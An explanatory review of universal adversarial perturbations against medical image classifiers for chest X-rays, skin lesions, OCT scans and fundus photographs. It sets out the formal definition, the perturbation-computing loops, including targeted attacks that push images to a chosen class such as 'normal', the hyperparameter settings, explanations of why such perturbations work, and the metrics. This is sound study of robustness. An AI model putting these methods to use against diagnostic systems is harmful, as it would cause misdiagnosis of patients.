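# Universal adversarial perturbations against chest X-ray, dermatology and fundus classifiers

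## What a universal perturbation is and which medical classifiers it was tried on

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single faint pattern that changes an image classifier's output on most images it is added to. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues demonstrated such patterns in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) against networks that recognise everyday photographs. From 2020 onwards, researchers also computed them for networks that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays, sort skin lesions by type, or detect disease in retinal images.

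### From pixels to a diagnosis

Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) scaled the medical images in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* to 299 by 299 pixels. A computer stores a colour image of that size as a list of 268,203 numbers, three per pixel. A deep neural network passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, sums the products and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer has one output per class, and these outputs become scores that add up to 1. The class with the highest score is the prediction. For example, a pneumonia classifier might give 0.97 for "pneumonia" and 0.03 for "normal", and so predict pneumonia.

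Training sets the weights. For each batch of labelled images, the software computes the gradient of the error, which is how much the error would change with a small change in each weight. It then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

An attacker can do the same calculation on the pixels. With the weights held fixed, the gradient with respect to the image gives the direction to move each pixel value to raise the error. Each shift can be tiny because a quarter of a million of them add up to a large change in the scores. An adversarial perturbation is a change of this sort that is hard for a person to see but enough to push the image over the boundary between two classes. Random noise of the same size, usually called a random control, is a useful comparison because its shifts mostly cancel out.

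Until 2016, most work concerned image-specific perturbations, where the attacker needs access to the model to compute a new pattern for each image. With a universal perturbation, the attacker computes one pattern and adds it to every image.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define it as follows. Let $\hat{k}(x)$ be the class that the classifier assigns to image $x$, and let $\mu$ be the distribution from which the images come. A pattern $v$ is universal if

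$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu}\big(\hat{k}(x+v)\neq \hat{k}(x)\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

The condition on the left caps the size of the pattern. With $p=\infty$, the norm is the largest change to any single pixel value; with $p=2$, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The condition on the right sets the minimum fooling rate, which is the share of images whose predicted class changes. The attacker chooses $\delta$, so "most images" has no fixed threshold, and patterns with fooling rates of 60% and 95% can both be called universal.

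The medical studies give the perturbation size as a percentage, $\zeta$, which is the norm of the perturbation divided by the average norm of an image in the dataset. The percentage accounts for the scale of the images, without which a cap such as $\xi=10$ means little. The original ImageNet experiments used $\xi=10$ where the average image norm was about 250 and $\xi=2000$ where it was about 50,000, so $\zeta$ was 4% in both cases.

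### What the attacker wants and what the attacker has

The definition above describes a non-targeted attack, which succeeds if the predicted class changes to any other class. A targeted attack succeeds only if the prediction changes to a class the attacker picked beforehand, such as "normal". *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) defines this as $N(x+\delta)=y_t$ for a sufficiently large set of images $x$, where $N$ is the network, $\delta$ is now the pattern itself and $y_t$ is the attacker's class.

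Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. Hirano, Koga and Takemoto (2020) point out in *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases* that anyone can have this access to open-source medical models. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs or works on a different model instead. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, call this other model a substitute model and assume that it was trained on the same data as the target or similar data. An attack that uses a substitute depends on transfer, which means that a perturbation made on one model also works against another.

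Adding a finished pattern to an image requires no access to the model, but computing the pattern requires either the gradients of some model or a great many queries. Whether a pattern computed on one model damages another model's performance has to be measured, so "universal" does not imply that an attack works without access to the target model.

### The original result on everyday photographs

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues posted their paper in 2016 and published it at a computer vision conference in 2017. They attacked six networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes: CaffeNet, VGG-F, VGG-16, VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. For each network, they computed a pattern from 10,000 training images, about ten per class, and added it to 50,000 validation images not used to compute it. When they capped the largest pixel change, fooling rates ranged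 from 77.8% for VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F. When they capped the sum of squared changes instead, the rates ranged from 82.0% to 90.3%.

The fooling rate differed by at most 2.4 percentage points between the images used to produce the pattern and new ones. This is the evidence that the pattern is universal across images, since one fitted only to its 10,000 images would have failed on the other 50,000. Even 500 images, fewer than one per class, were enough for a fooling rate above 30% on GoogLeNet. Each network also had more than one such pattern, as five runs with the images in different orders gave five patterns with little numerical overlap.

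These figures are dated. All six networks are designs from 2015 or earlier, and better algorithms soon followed. Zhang and colleagues list a later method that reached 97.4% on VGG-16, compared with 78.3% for the original, and 90.2% on ResNet-152, compared with 84.0%.

### Three meanings of "universal"

The sense in the formal definition is universality across images: one pattern, one model, many images. The plain word is best kept for this.

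The 2016 paper also tested each pattern on the other five networks and found that it kept part of its effect. It therefore called the patterns "to some extent" "doubly universal", meaning that they work across both images and models. The qualification tends to get lost. *Universal Adversarial Framework to Improve Adversarial Robustness for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (Mukherjee, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2023) chose universal perturbations for its defence partly because of this "doubly universal nature", as if it were part of the definition. But a universal perturbation can work on nearly every image that one network sees and have no effect on another network. "Transfer" is the clearer word for success across models.

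Recent work still conflates universality with transferability. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) attack large networks that turn microscope images of tissue into features for other programs. The title names the two properties separately, and the abstract applies universality to images and datasets and transferability to unseen models. The introduction, however, uses "universality" to mean that one perturbation works "across a wide range of models and data", which includes transferability.

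In *Stabilized Medical Image Attacks*, Qi, Gong and colleagues (2021) sought one method that would work on fundus photographs (colour photographs of the back of the eye), CT slices and endoscopy frames, and largely succeeded. Their attack cut the accuracy of a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 81.3% to 57.4%, and that of a network that outlines the lungs in CT slices from 87.8% to 60.8%. But the method computes a new perturbation from the gradient of each image, so there is no reason to expect the perturbation for one fundus photograph to work on another. Qi and colleagues do not call their perturbations universal, and their results do not show whether a universal perturbation exists for any of these networks.

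### The medical images

Five public datasets carry most of the medical work.

| Dataset | Kind of image | Classes | Images in the attack studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2018 | colour close-up of a skin lesion | 7 | 7,000 training, 3,015 test |
| Kermany chest X-rays | greyscale X-ray | 2 | 1,800 training, 540 test |
| Kermany OCT | greyscale cross-section of the retina | 4 | 7,840 training, 3,360 test |
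| COVIDx | greyscale chest X-ray | 3 | 13,569 training, 231 test |
| APTOS 2019 | colour fundus photograph | 5 | 3,662, in four-fold cross-validation |

*The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes the ISIC 2018 images, 10,015 in all, which came from a university clinic in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland. They were taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifier that doctors hold against the skin. Three of the seven classes are malignant or may become so: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, and a class that combines actinic keratosis with Bowen's disease, both early forms of squamous cell carcinoma. The other four are ordinary moles (melanocytic nevi), benign keratoses, dermatofibromas and vascular lesions. Moles make up two thirds of the images, and only 115 images show dermatofibromas.

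The chest X-rays and OCT scans come from the same release, *Large Dataset of Labeled Optical Coherence Tomography (OCT) and Chest X-Ray Images* (Kermany, 2018). The X-rays are of children, and the attack studies label them normal or pneumonia, merging viral and bacterial pneumonia. The four OCT labels are choroidal neovascularisation (abnormal new blood vessels beneath the retina), diabetic macular edema (fluid in the central retina caused by diabetes), drusen (deposits typical of early age-related macular degeneration) and normal. Hirano and colleagues (2021) drew equal numbers of images per class from each collection, so random guessing would be right half the time on their X-rays and a quarter of the time on their OCT scans.

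A weakness of these test sets is that some images may show a lesion or an eye that is also in the training set. Tschandl and colleagues included several pictures of some lesions, at different angles and magnifications, and Hirano and colleagues divided the images at random. Hirano and colleagues also sampled the OCT scans at random and don't mention separating them by patient, although the dataset has many scans per person.

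In *COVID-Net*, Wang, Lin and Wong (2020) built the COVIDx dataset by merging five public collections of chest X-rays, with the labels normal, non-COVID pneumonia and COVID-19. They used it to train an open-source network, also called COVID-Net. The published version of the dataset has 13,975 images, 358 of them COVID-19 cases. The 2020 attack study used a version downloaded on 1 May 2020, which had only 183 COVID-19 images. The test set contained 31 of these, so a single image changes any test percentage for that class by about three points.

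The APTOS 2019 dataset contains fundus photographs from the Aravind Eye Hospital in India, which clinicians graded on a five-step scale for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes. Mukherjee and colleagues report that 49.3% of the photographs show no retinopathy, 10.1% are mild, 27.3% moderate, 8% severe and 5.3% proliferative, the stage at which fragile new blood vessels grow.

### OCT scans are not fundus photographs

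In the most cited of the medical studies, Hirano and colleagues (2021) used OCT scans as the retinal images and no fundus photographs, although they call the task "referable diabetic retinopathy" classification.

The two kinds of image have little in common. A fundus photograph is a flat colour picture of the retinal surface, with the optic disc and the blood vessels in view. An OCT scan is a greyscale slice through the layers of the retina. Screening programmes for diabetic retinopathy in higher-income countries rely mainly on the photographs, according to the review *How early can we detect diabetic retinopathy?*

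The label "referable diabetic retinopathy" doesn't fit the diseases either. *An interpretable multiple-instance approach for the detection of referable diabetic retinopathy* defines it as retinopathy of at least moderate grade, or macular edema. Of the four OCT classes, only diabetic macular edema meets that definition, and no scan has a retinopathy grade. The word "referable" probably comes from the original work on the dataset. According to Shaw's *AI, Transfer Learning, and Retinal Disease*, the system in that work sorted scans into urgent referrals (neovascularisation or macular edema), routine referrals (drusen) and patients to keep under observation.

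*Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto, 2022) used the same scans and mostly called the task "retinal disease classification", which is accurate. Mukherjee and colleagues still repeat the old label, listing diabetic retinopathy among the tasks that earlier work on universal perturbations had attacked. Their own experiments are the ones relevant to fundus classifiers.

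### Why the networks start from ImageNet

Most of these medical classifiers began as networks for everyday photographs. Labelled medical images are scarce, and a network with millions of weights is hard to train from scratch on a few thousand of them. Developers therefore take a network with ImageNet weights, which already responds to edges, textures and shapes, and fine-tune it by continuing the training on medical images. They must replace the last layer, which has 1,000 outputs for the ImageNet classes. Mukherjee and colleagues used a new layer with five outputs, one for each grade. In the 2021 study, Hirano and colleagues also replaced the last layer in seven standard architectures (Inception V3, VGG16, VGG19, ResNet50, Inception ResNet V2, DenseNet 121 and DenseNet 169) and then retrained every layer.

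The benefit of starting from ImageNet weights depends on the task. For comparison, Minagi and colleagues also trained Inception V3 from random weights, with six times as many passes through the data. On skin lesions, the network trained from scratch reached 79.2% accuracy, against 87.7% for the fine-tuned one. On OCT scans and chest X-rays, the two differed by a fraction of a percentage point, and the network trained from scratch was slightly ahead on the X-rays.

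## How a universal perturbation is computed

A universal perturbation must stay within a size limit and reach a minimum fooling rate. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found one with a simple loop over a set of images, and the main medical studies use a variant of this method. The method is white-box because each step needs the model's gradients. Attackers without the weights can run it on a substitute model and rely on the perturbation transferring to the target, or they can use a query-based method instead.

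### The loop

The pattern starts at zero, $v=0$. The loop then takes the training images one at a time and does the following for each image $x_i$:

1. Add the current pattern to the image and classify the result. If the class differs from that of the clean image, the pattern already works here, so move on to the next image.
2. If the class is the same, compute a small extra step $\Delta v_i$ that would take $x_i+v$ over a class boundary.
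3. Add the step to the pattern and project the sum back to the size limit: $v \leftarrow \mathcal{P}_{p,\xi}(v+\Delta v_i)$.

After each pass through the images, the software computes the fooling rate on the whole set. The original loop stops when this rate exceeds the target $1-\delta$.

Each step comes from the gradients at a single image, but the result is universal because all the steps accumulate in one pattern, and because an image contributes a step only when the pattern so far has failed on it.

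The projection replaces an oversized pattern with the nearest one that respects the cap:

$$\mathcal{P}_{p,\xi}(v)=\arg\min_{v'}\|v-v'\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|v'\|_p\le\xi .$$

For the two norms in use, this has a simple form. With $p=\infty$, it clips each pixel value $v_j$ separately. With $p=2$, it shrinks the whole pattern by one factor:

$$v_j\leftarrow\max(-\xi,\min(\xi,v_j))\qquad\text{or}\qquad v\leftarrow v\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{\xi}{\|v\|_2}\right).$$

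For example, with a cap of 10, clipping changes the three-pixel pattern $(12,-4,7)$ to $(10,-4,7)$. The original pattern has an $L_2$ norm of about 14.5, so the $L_2$ projection multiplies every value by 0.69, which gives about $(8.3,-2.8,4.8)$.

The loop stops at the first universal perturbation that is good enough, rather than searching for the smallest one or the best one of a given size. A different order of images therefore leads to a different perturbation.

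### DeepFool steps and fast-gradient-sign steps

The original loop and the medical version differ mainly in how they compute $\Delta v_i$.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used DeepFool, a method that approximates the shortest step to the nearest class boundary. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, write it out in full. Let $f_k$ be the network's raw output for class $k$, before it turns the outputs into scores that add up to 1, and let $c$ be the current class. For every other class $k$, compute the gap in output and the gap in gradient:

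$$g_k=f_k(x_i+v)-f_c(x_i+v),\qquad w_k=\nabla f_k(x_i+v)-\nabla f_c(x_i+v).$$

If the outputs were linear in the pixels, the boundary with class $k$ would lie at a distance of $|g_k|/\|w_k\|_2$. DeepFool picks the class $l$ with the smallest distance and steps straight towards it:

$$\Delta v_i=\frac{|g_l|}{\|w_l\|_2^2}\,w_l .$$

Because a real network is not linear, one such step may not change the class. DeepFool then repeats the calculation from the new point until the class changes.

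The medical studies replaced DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method, which needs only the gradient of a single loss. The loss $\mathcal{L}(x,c)$ is the same error measure that training reduces, here with the network's own prediction $c$ as the label. Hirano and colleagues give the steps in the COVID-Net study as

$$\Delta v_i=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x_i+v,c)\big)\ \ (p=\infty),\qquad \Delta v_i=\epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x_i+v,c)}{\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x_i+v,c)\|_2}\ \ (p=2).$$

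The first formula moves every pixel by the same amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. The second moves the whole image a distance $\epsilon$ along the gradient. Each raises the loss more than any other step of the same size in its norm, as long as the loss is roughly linear over that distance.

Hirano and colleagues explain that the fast gradient sign method replaced DeepFool because it takes less computation and can produce both targeted and non-targeted perturbations, whereas DeepFool produces only non-targeted ones.

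A fast-gradient-sign step has a fixed length, so it may not reach a decision boundary. The medical version therefore classifies the image again after the step and keeps the step only if the class has changed. An image more than one step away from any boundary contributes nothing until steps from other images have changed the pattern enough to bring it within one step. If $\epsilon$ is so small that no image changes class in one step, the pattern stays at zero.

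### Aiming at a chosen class

Hirano and Takemoto (2019), in *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations*, adapted the loop so that it pushes images into a class $y_t$ of the attacker's choice. Most of it stays the same. The first test now asks whether the perturbed image is in class $y_t$, and the loop computes a step for every image that is not. The step lowers the loss for the target class instead of raising it for the predicted class, so both the label and the sign change:

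$$\Delta v_i=-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x_i+v,y_t)\big)\ \ (p=\infty),\qquad \Delta v_i=-\epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x_i+v,y_t)}{\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x_i+v,y_t)\|_2}\ \ (p=2).$$

The loop keeps the step only if it makes the classifier assign the image to class $y_t$. It stops when the classifier assigns every training image to $y_t$ or after a set number of passes.

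Hirano and Takemoto first tried this on everyday images. For CIFAR-10, which has very small pictures in ten classes, they made up to ten passes through 10,000 images. Patterns with $\zeta=5\%$ sent more than 80% of test images to the chosen class. The task was harder on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. There they made up to five passes through 40,000 images and tried three target classes on three networks. At $\zeta=6\%$, the targeted success rate ranged from 29% for broccoli on VGG-16 to 74% for stone wall on ResNet-50. At $\zeta=8\%$, it ranged from 59% to 91%. Random patterns of the same size had success rates below 1%.

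The same research group used the settings below in the medical studies. For patterns capped in the $L_\infty$ norm, the last column converts the percentage $\zeta$ into the largest change to a single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Images | Training images used | Step size $\epsilon$ | Maximum passes | Perturbation size $\zeta$ | Largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 0.0024 | 15 | 4% (targeted: 2%) | 10.1 (5.1) |
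| Skin lesions | 7,000 | 0.0024 | 15 | 4% (targeted: 2%) | 9.5 (4.7) |
| OCT scans | 7,840 | 0.0024 | 15 | 6% | 15.2 |
| COVIDx X-rays | 13,569 | 0.001 | 15 | 1% or 2% | 2.4 or 4.7 |

The step sizes and the norms must be on different pixel scales. For skin lesions, a $\zeta$ of 4% corresponds to an $L_2$ cap of 3,426, but fifteen passes over 7,000 images allow at most 105,000 steps of length 0.0024, which add up to no more than 252. The networks presumably received pixel values rescaled to a small range, as is usual, so anyone who repeats the attack has to convert $\epsilon$ and $\xi$ to the same scale.

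### What one pattern can do to a linear model

A linear model with two classes shows the limits of a single pattern. Suppose that an X-ray has only four pixels and that the model computes one score,

$$s(x)=w\cdot x+b,\qquad w=(2,-1,3,-2),\quad b=-1,$$

and predicts pneumonia if the score is positive and normal if it is negative. Adding a pattern gives

$$s(x+v)=s(x)+w\cdot v .$$

The last term does not depend on $x$, so the pattern shifts the score of every image by the same amount.

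Suppose the cap is 0.1 per pixel. The largest downward shift comes from lowering each pixel with a positive weight and raising each pixel with a negative one. This gives $v=(-0.1,\,0.1,\,-0.1,\,0.1)$ and a shift of $-0.8$. The opposite pattern, $-v$, shifts every score by $+0.8$.

| Image | Pixels | Clean score | Score with $v$ | Score with $-v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4) | 0.7, pneumonia | −0.1, normal | 1.5, pneumonia |
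| B | (0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | 0.3, pneumonia | −0.5, normal | 1.1, pneumonia |
| C | (0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2) | −0.1, normal | −0.9, normal | 0.7, pneumonia |
| D | (0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4) | −0.5, normal | −1.3, normal | 0.3, pneumonia |

Either pattern puts all four images in one class, which changes two of the four predictions. Changing all four predictions would require a single shift that is both below −0.7 to flip A and above +0.5 to flip D, which is impossible. The fooling rate therefore cannot exceed 50%, however large the pattern. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, make the same point about linear models in general: with balanced classes, one vector can fool only half of the points, although every point is fooled by either $v$ or $-v$.

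The original loop fails on these four images. If the cap is loose enough not to matter, the DeepFool step for A lowers all scores by slightly more than 0.7, which flips B as well. C is still normal, so its step changes the shift to just above +0.1, and the step for D changes it to just above +0.5. A and B are then back in the pneumonia class, and the next pass repeats the cycle. With a target fooling rate of 80%, the loop would run forever, which is one reason to limit the number of passes.

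A linear model can still be very easy to attack within this limit. A greyscale image of 299 by 299 pixels has 89,401 values. If all the weights are the same size, a pattern that matches their signs makes 89,401 small contributions to the score, all in the same direction. With random signs, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is only as large as 299 of them, the square root of 89,401. The matched pattern therefore shifts the score about 300 times as much as a random control of the same size.

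Hirano and colleagues used real chest X-rays, half normal and half showing pneumonia. Non-targeted patterns against VGG16 and VGG19 had fooling rates of 49% to 50% and made the networks assign most images to one class, as in the four-pixel example. The $L_2$ pattern against Inception V3 had a fooling rate of 81.7%, above the 50% limit, and the network mostly predicted pneumonia for normal X-rays and normal for X-rays with pneumonia.

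Adding the same pattern lowered the pneumonia score of most pneumonia images and raised it for most normal ones, which no linear model could do. For a small pattern $v$, the score changes by roughly $\nabla s(x)\cdot v$. In a linear model, the gradient is $w$ for every image, so the pattern changes every score by the same amount. In Inception V3, either the gradient must differ enough between the two kinds of image to reverse the sign of this product, or the score must be noticeably nonlinear over a change as large as the pattern.

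The VGG results do not show that those networks are linear. The loop may simply have missed a pattern that swaps the classes.

With more than two classes, a high fooling rate is not evidence of non-linearity, because moving every image into one rare class changes almost every prediction. In the skin-lesion test set, two thirds of the images are ordinary moles and 1.3% are dermatofibromas. Sending every image to the mole class would change about a third of the predictions, while sending them all to dermatofibroma would change nearly all. Hirano and colleagues suspect this is why their pattern against Inception V3 sent most skin lesions to two classes that are rare in the data, dermatofibroma and the combined class of actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease.

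### Why the same step works on different images

A linear model is vulnerable to a single pattern because its decision boundary has the same orientation everywhere. A deep network's boundary is more complicated, but the first explanation of universal perturbations was that the steps computed at different images still have much in common.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether the orientation of CaffeNet's decision boundary near one image is related to its orientation near another. They argued that if the orientations were unrelated, the best universal perturbation would have to be about as large as random noise that changes the class, which has an $L_2$ norm of roughly 20,000 for most ImageNet images. Their universal perturbation had a norm of 2,000 and fooled the network on 85% of images, while random vectors of the same norm fooled it on only 10%.

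They then measured the boundary's orientations directly. For each validation image, they computed the smallest perturbation that changes its class, which is perpendicular to the boundary at the point where it crosses. They scaled these vectors to length 1, made them the columns of a matrix, and computed its singular values, which measure how much of the vectors lies along each of a series of perpendicular directions. For a two-class linear model, all the columns are parallel, so only one singular value is nonzero. The singular values fall slowly for random columns but fell quickly for CaffeNet, so a few directions accounted for most of the boundary's orientations.

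To check that these directions matter for an attack, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a random vector of norm 2,000 from the space spanned by the first 100. On images not used in the calculation, it had a fooling rate of nearly 38%, almost four times the rate for unrestricted random vectors but less than half the computed pattern's 85%. The shared directions explain part of the effect, and the loop's choice of one direction among them explains much of the rest.

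In their 2017 follow-up, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues asked how much a flat boundary could explain about universal perturbations. With the distance from an image to the boundary set to 1, they proved that if the perpendiculars to the boundary near different images lie in a space of $m$ dimensions, there is a universal direction with a norm of order $\sqrt{m}$. Random noise needs a norm of order $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. However, $m$ in deep networks is typically larger than the number of classes, so the bound is too loose to explain why real universal perturbations are so small. The theorem also concerns directions, so it requires only that either $v$ or $-v$ works for each image.

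They therefore turned to curvature. If the boundary bends towards an image along some direction, a step in that direction crosses it sooner than it would cross a flat boundary. Their second theorem says that if the boundary has a curvature of at least $\kappa$ along most directions in a shared $m$-dimensional space, there is a universal vector with a norm of about

$$\frac{1}{\kappa\sqrt{m}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}} .$$

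The proof draws the vector at random from that space. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this on LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10, estimating the most curved directions from only 100 images. Random vectors from the space of those directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of validation images. The original loop achieved a similar rate but needed at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the space of perpendiculars, which the flat model predicts would fool the network, did much worse.

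The curvature result is the stronger of the two because the random vectors did about as well as a purpose-built attack, but it comes from a small network on small images. It might also explain the swapped chest X-rays if Inception V3's boundary bends one way near the normal images and the other way near those with pneumonia, which Hirano and colleagues did not measure.

### The pattern as a feature

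The geometric work shows that images share vulnerable directions, but it does not show what those directions contain. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, connected them to individual classes. They tracked the score of one class as they added increasing amounts of a pattern to an image. Adding a faint diamond striping made a network trained on CIFAR-10 classify a deer, and almost any other image, as a frog. Subtracting the striping had much the same effect, whereas in a linear model a pattern that raises a score when added must lower it when subtracted.

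Jetley and colleagues found that the class score was approximately a sum of two parts,

$$F(x)\approx G(x\cdot d)+H(\text{the rest of } x),$$

where $d$ is the direction of the pattern. To the extent that this holds, adding the pattern changes the first part and leaves the second alone, with little regard to what the image shows. The network also needs these directions for its ordinary work. According to Jetley and colleagues, suppressing its response to them costs accuracy.

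In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) proposed that a universal perturbation acts as a feature and the image acts as noise. They compared VGG19's raw outputs for an image alone, a perturbation alone and the two combined. If the outputs for the combination correlate strongly with those for the perturbation and weakly with those for the image, the perturbation dominates.

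They first validated the measure on sums of two ordinary photographs. Of 1,000 sums, 445 were assigned the class of one of the two photographs, and in 96% of these it was the photograph with the higher correlation. Then they added a targeted universal perturbation for "sea lion" to a photograph. The network's outputs for the result correlated strongly with its outputs for the perturbation alone and almost not at all with those for the photograph. A non-targeted universal perturbation also dominated the photograph, but less clearly. Image-specific perturbations did not dominate, as the outputs for such a perturbation alone bore little relation to those for the perturbed image. The main plots use a single photograph, with others in a supplement, so they illustrate the idea but give limited evidence of how general it is.

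If this view is right, it should hardly matter which images the attacker uses to compute a pattern. Zhang and colleagues found this to be roughly true for targeted patterns.

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, examined what kind of feature a universal perturbation is, using targeted perturbations against a ResNet-18 trained on ten groups of ImageNet classes. When magnified, these perturbations showed recognisable pieces of the target class, such as a bird or a cat's head, and the most recognisable patches were also the most effective on their own. The universal perturbations still worked to some extent when shifted sideways or vertically, whereas the success rate of image-specific perturbations fell to chance level (10%) when the shift exceeded eight pixels.

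The universal perturbations carried little information about what their target classes look like. Park and colleagues gave every training image a random label and added the universal perturbation for that label, so that the perturbation was the only clue to the label. A new network trained on these images classified 23.2% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 74.5% when the perturbations were image-specific. Accuracy fell as each universal perturbation was computed from more images, from 57.4% with eight images to 34.3% with 16 and 19.1% with 256. A perturbation that has to work on every image seems to consist of a few crude cues that the network responds to against any background.

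The geometric and feature accounts are mostly compatible, since a direction that moves every image into the same class is much the same as a strong feature of that class. The feature account fits the skin-lesion and OCT results, where most perturbed images end up in one or two classes, but not the Inception V3 result on chest X-rays. A pattern that acted like a feature of pneumonia would make the network predict pneumonia for every image, yet this perturbation also turned pneumonia into normal. All of these explanations come from experiments on everyday images, so applying them to medical networks with two to seven classes is an extrapolation.

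### From single images to batches, and newer methods

Most later methods drop the image-by-image loop. They treat the pattern as the only adjustable quantity and raise the average loss over the training images,

$$\max_{\|v\|_p\le\xi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i+v),y_i\big),$$

where $y_i$ is the class that the network predicts for the clean image. The software computes the gradient for a small batch of images at once, averages it, and updates the pattern as if it were training a network. A step that helps on one image and hurts on many others no longer gets through. On the four-pixel example, this method would push all the scores upwards and keep them there instead of going back and forth, although the fooling rate would still be 50%.

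On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues used batches and a loss that compares the original class's score with the highest score among the other classes. With the original cap of 10 on the change to each pixel, they raised the fooling rate by 16 percentage points on VGG-16, to 94.3%, and by 6 points on ResNet-152, to 90.1%. Other researchers train a second network to generate the pattern, but Weng and colleagues compared the two approaches under matched conditions and found no significant difference in fooling rate.

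Two methods from 2025 build on this. The first, from Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, makes the problem harder during the computation. For each batch, it slightly adjusts the network's weights so that the network classifies the clean images more confidently, then adjusts the images for the same purpose. It then updates the pattern against the adjusted network and images. The permitted adjustments start small and grow with each pass. With 10,000 images, the average fooling rate over five networks is 95.9%, compared with 82.5% for the original loop and 95.0% for the best earlier method. With only 500 images, the average lead over the best earlier method grows to 12.1 percentage points.

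Hirano and colleagues used one simple attack, the older loop with fast-gradient-sign steps, so their fooling rates on medical images are lower bounds on what is possible. The rates near 50% for the VGG networks on chest X-rays are the most likely to rise with a better method.

*Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (Lee, Song and Son, 2025) uses no training images. The method adds random noise to the unfinished pattern, cuts out random regions, enlarges them and treats them as the images to attack. This works because the pattern has content of its own. The network classified one whole pattern as "safe" and pieces of it as "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". The average white-box fooling rate of nearly 90% is further evidence for the feature view.

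*Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, 2026) searches for a perturbation without using gradients. It keeps a population of candidate patterns, combines and mutates the better ones, and repeats. In place of projection, it lowers an oversized pattern's rating in proportion to the excess, and it tightens the cap as the search goes on. After 64 rounds, accuracy had fallen from 76.1% to 30.9% on ResNet-50 and from 81.1% to 58.2% on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which is a newer type of network than those in the medical studies. Gradient-based methods usually reduce accuracy more, but this search needs only the model's outputs.

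In their attack on pathology models, Wang and colleagues changed the objective rather than the search. These models output features, not a diagnosis, so there is no class boundary to cross. Wang and colleagues instead optimise the perturbation by comparing the features of clean and perturbed tissue images. They use classes only afterwards, to measure how far accuracy drops in a simple linear classifier that takes the features as input.

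## What fooling rates and targeted success rates measure

The medical studies report the success of an attack as one of two percentages. For non-targeted attacks, Hirano and colleagues use the fooling rate over a set of test images $X$:

$$R_f=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbb{I}\big(\hat{k}(x+v)\neq\hat{k}(x)\big).$$

For attacks aimed at a class $y$, they use the targeted success rate:

$$R_s=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbb{I}\big(\hat{k}(x+v)=y\big).$$

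The function $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition in its brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Neither formula uses the correct diagnosis. Only the first uses the clean prediction $\hat{k}(x)$, so an image that the classifier assigns to class $y$ both with and without the perturbation still counts as a targeted success.

### A changed prediction is not always a wrong one

Suppose a classifier gets 88 of 100 skin lesions right. A perturbation turns 70 of the right predictions wrong. It also changes eight of the twelve wrong ones, three to the correct class and five to another wrong class. The fooling rate is 78%, because 78 predictions changed. The error rate rises by 67 percentage points, from 12% to 79%, because there are 70 new errors and nine of the original twelve remain.

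If the model classified an image correctly, any change in its prediction is an error. The fooling rate and the error rate under attack can therefore differ only because of images the model already misclassified, and by at most the clean error rate. Inception V3 had a clean error rate of 2.4% on chest X-rays, so its fooling rate of 81.7% implies an error rate under attack between 79.3% and 84.1%. On skin lesions, its clean error rate was 12.3%, so its fooling rate of 92.2% is compatible with any error rate under attack from 79.9% to 100%. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (Mopuri, Shaj and Babu, 2020) avoided this ambiguity by testing only on images that the model classifies correctly, where the two rates are equal.

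The COVID-Net study defines the fooling rate as the share of images that the model does not assign to their actual class, which would make it an error rate, but its numbers fit the usual definition instead. The smaller of the two COVID-Net models misclassified 7.4% of the clean test images, or about 17 of 231. For the same model, Hirano and colleagues report a fooling rate of only 0.4%, or one image, for one of the random controls. If that were an error rate, the faint noise would have had to correct about 16 errors, which it could hardly do, whereas it could easily change one prediction.

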